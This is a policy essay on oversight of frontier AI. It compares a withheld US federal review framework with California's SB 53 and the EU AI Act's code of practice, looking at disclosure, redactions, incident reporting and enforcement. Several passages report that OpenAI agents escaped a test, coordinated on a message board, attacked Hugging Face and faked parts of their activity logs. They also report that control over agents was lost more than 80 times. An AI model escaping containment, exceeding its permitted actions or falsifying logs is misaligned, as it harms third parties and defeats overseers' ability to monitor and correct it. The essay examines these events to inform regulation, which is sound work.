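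Section 702 lapsed in June, but the collection continues under the court's March approval, which runs until March 2027. According to EPIC, which sued for the unpublished ruling on November 24, it is the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. In June, fifteen years after his first warning, Wyden (2026) still could not tell the public what the judges had found. He urged senators to read his description of the findings, which was available only in a secure Senate office.

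### Arguing about the authority for AI reviews

No court is known to have approved the AI framework, even in secret. The only record the government has cited on its legal authority is a draft executive order, which it is withholding. The framework may need much less authority than the telephone program did, because AI developers can in principle decline and the telephone companies had to obey. But if officials start treating the review as compulsory, an outsider should be able to dispute their reading of whatever law they rely on.

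That dispute would not require anyone to publish the NSA's tests. Suppose officials believed export law let the Commerce Department hold back any model above the secret threshold until its review was finished. A developer's lawyer could challenge that belief knowing only the claim and the statute. A private briefing for committees would not replace that challenge if members had to read the claim as they did in 2010, without staff or outside lawyers to help them find its weak points.

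Some legal questions depend on secret facts, such as whether a test result shows the kind of danger needed for a statute to apply. In those cases, a judge could let a lawyer with a security clearance argue the developer's side, much as the surveillance court now hears from outside advocates.

The oversight board made a similar distinction for surveillance. It wanted the government to debate the purpose and legal framework of domestic programmes in public, and it encouraged judges to separate sensitive facts from legal analysis so that officials could publish the analysis. It did not ask the NSA to reveal which telephone numbers it was searching for.

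## Public rules with confidential reports in California and the European Union

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which edited a draft of the unpublished federal framework, also work under two public sets of AI rules. California has a statute on the most powerful models, and the European Union has a statute backed by a voluntary code of practice. Under both, developers publish some safety information and keep sensitive details from the public. These two systems are the closest existing alternatives to secret rules, though neither includes a classified test.

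### Whom California's law covers

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A group of experts then advised the state to adopt an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), under this approach developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the developers' claims.

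Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before are classed as "large" and have more duties.

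Suppose Birch, the invented developer that has not read the federal framework, plans to use 0.8 × 10^26 operations on a first training run and 0.3 × 10^26 on refining the model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law will cover Birch, but with revenue of $80 million it will not count as large. Birch can work this out before it rents any computers, but it cannot check its plans against the NSA's classified threshold.

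### What developers publish

California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models before release. The law uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed materially, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

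If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. A smaller developer like Birch publishes a much shorter report, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

These reports are due by the day the developer "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available for others to use. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count, so government testers could examine it before the developer had published anything. But if a trusted partner started using the model to repair its own software, the developer would arguably have to publish its report then, perhaps weeks before the public could buy access. A hospital that was not a trusted partner would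 still have to wait for the model, but it would have some warning of what the model could do.

### Redactions and confidential reports

A developer may black out passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. For example, it might write that a missing paragraph describes an unfixed flaw in hospital software. A few months later, a reader could ask whether the manufacturer had fixed the flaw and, if so, why the paragraph was still missing.

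The White House, by contrast, withheld its entire framework. But a weakness of California's rule is that developers do not have to send the state the unredacted version, so no official routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary.

Other information goes straight to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

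The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, and only emergency office staff with a specific need may read the reports on internal use. From 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. That report must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site.

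The law also protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a catastrophic danger. An employee may know what a developer has redacted, so these reports are one of the few ways the state could learn that the developer had hidden something improperly.

California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so such a company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

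Other states have copied much of California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. It allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Illinois has passed a similar law.

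### Europe's voluntary code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

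A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The company may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing a systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The NSA has no comparable duty to name the models it finds above its threshold.

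The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which gave them more influence than most other participants. But the experts published three drafts before the final version, so anyone could object to a term while it could still change.

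Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Meta could read the code, work out the consequences of refusing and explain its decision in public, whereas a developer deciding whether to join the American framework has to guess what officials would do if it declined.

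A company that signs the safety chapter gives its complete safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of finalising it. It also sends a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on the European market. A company acting in good faith may send this report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. Companies may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

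The company publishes only summaries of the framework and model reports it gives the AI Office, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may share the full documents with other authorities and experts who help apply the Act, but everyone who receives them must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

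| | California | European Union, for companies that signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with explained redactions | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public where necessary |
| Report on each model | Public by deployment, with explained redactions | Full text to the AI Office around release, summary to the public where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Confidential first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
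| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Californians can therefore read more of what a developer writes, while European officials can check the passages withheld from the public. A law could provide both kinds of access by requiring developers to publish a redacted framework and send officials the full version.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that breaks the rules. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Before imposing a fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine afterwards. These steps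 made a fine unlikely in the first few months. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge how well Europe's system works.

### California's first year

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that level of risk but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed the claim.

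Whoever was right, the group could make the accusation only because it could read OpenAI's commitments. If officials broke a term of the federal framework, for example by keeping a model longer than allowed, no outsider could check their conduct against the text.

A much harder case for SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

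The official's reading is understandable. An incident qualifies if a catastrophe happens, or if a person is hurt and either someone has stolen or tampered with a model's weights or a developer has lost control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have hurt anyone. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

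That last category may fit better than the official acknowledged. The evaluation group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability rather than their honesty. The state could reply that cheating on a test did not make a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths materially more likely. Both positions are reasonable, and anyone can join the argument because the definition is public.

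The public could also see that the law needed changing. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state proposed a wider duty to report incidents. If the federal framework has a similar gap in its definitions, only officials and the companies they briefed can notice it.

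Still, the episode shows how little the state could see. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and chose to let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. The two groups examined only an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned the previous November that the law contained "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general would have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

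Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These were responses to an investigation, not the safety documents that SB 53 requires, but the dispute suggests that the European arrangement, in which officials routinely receive the full documents, is better.

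The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. It states that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number became public through a subpoena and a lawsuit. Many of those incidents may have been harmless, but a reporting rule that covers only deaths, injuries and the most alarming deception would miss most of them even if every company obeyed it.

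### The power to stop a release

Some defenders of the federal framework could object that publishing a safety plan does not stop a dangerous model. If government testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, they could warn its developer before release. In California, the developer could publish a frank account of the danger and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed that. The European code is stricter because companies that sign it promise not to release a model until they have judged its risks acceptable. But the companies make that judgment themselves, and the AI Office may receive the full report only on the day of release.

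This is a real advantage of testing before release, but it comes from the test and its timing. The federal testers would be just as early if the public could read their procedure. President Trump's order does not let them stop a release either.

Public law can also give governments the power to stop a model. The EU can already order a withdrawal, and California may gain a similar power. On November 18, a state agency recommended that California set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency also recommended a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Legislature has not yet passed these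 proposals. Newsom had already signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent assessors and a public register of AI auditors that the testing would need.

### What an intelligence agency adds

California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office rely heavily on tests that developers run or arrange, and neither intercepts foreign hackers' messages. If the NSA knows that a foreign government is looking for a way into a certain kind of power-station controller, it can test whether a new model would help. A developer wouldn't know to run that test, and neither office would know to ask for it.

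No public rule can make up for this lack of knowledge, which is a good reason for the federal government to have its own classified test, but not to hide the procedure as well. California's law already allows redactions for national security, and a federal version could do the same for any sentence that might reveal an intelligence source. Neither the California system nor the EU one shows how officials would explain the result of a classified test to a developer who disputed it. The rulings on the no-fly list offer a better precedent for that.

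### The risk of a checklist

Companies can treat published rules as a checklist. If a law required five specific safety tests, a developer could train its model to pass them and neglect a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

California avoided this by leaving the content of each framework to the developer. The California State Assembly's own analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

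The opposite danger is that a developer promises very little and keeps its promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently warned that many of them were quietly weakening their commitments, according to KQED. SB 53 still lets a large developer weaken its commitments, but requires it to publish and explain each material change. The baseline standards that California is considering would set a minimum for what a developer must promise. They would also bring back some of the risk that developers treat the rules as a checklist, which independent testers could reduce by choosing some of their tests without warning.

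Secret rules would not solve the problem either, because the developers most able to exploit the federal framework have already read it, so hiding the test is the better defence.

### The case for a secret text after California and Europe

The two systems show that governments can publish rules for frontier AI without giving up necessary secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept releasing models under both systems while protecting their weights and trade secrets.

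The California and EU rules show that deadlines, duties and the grounds for keeping something confidential can be public, so the White House needs a specific reason for hiding its own. They do not show that officials could safely publish all of the federal framework, because it may explain how government reviewers guard an unreleased model, and neither text does. There is also no good evidence yet that either system has made AI safer.

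Keeping the framework secret also makes it harder for the federal and state systems to work together. California's emergency office may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's rule if the federal one is at least as strict. If the framework contains incident-reporting terms, a developer could perhaps send one report instead of two. But the emergency office would first have to compare those terms with California's, which it can't do unless federal officials share the framework.
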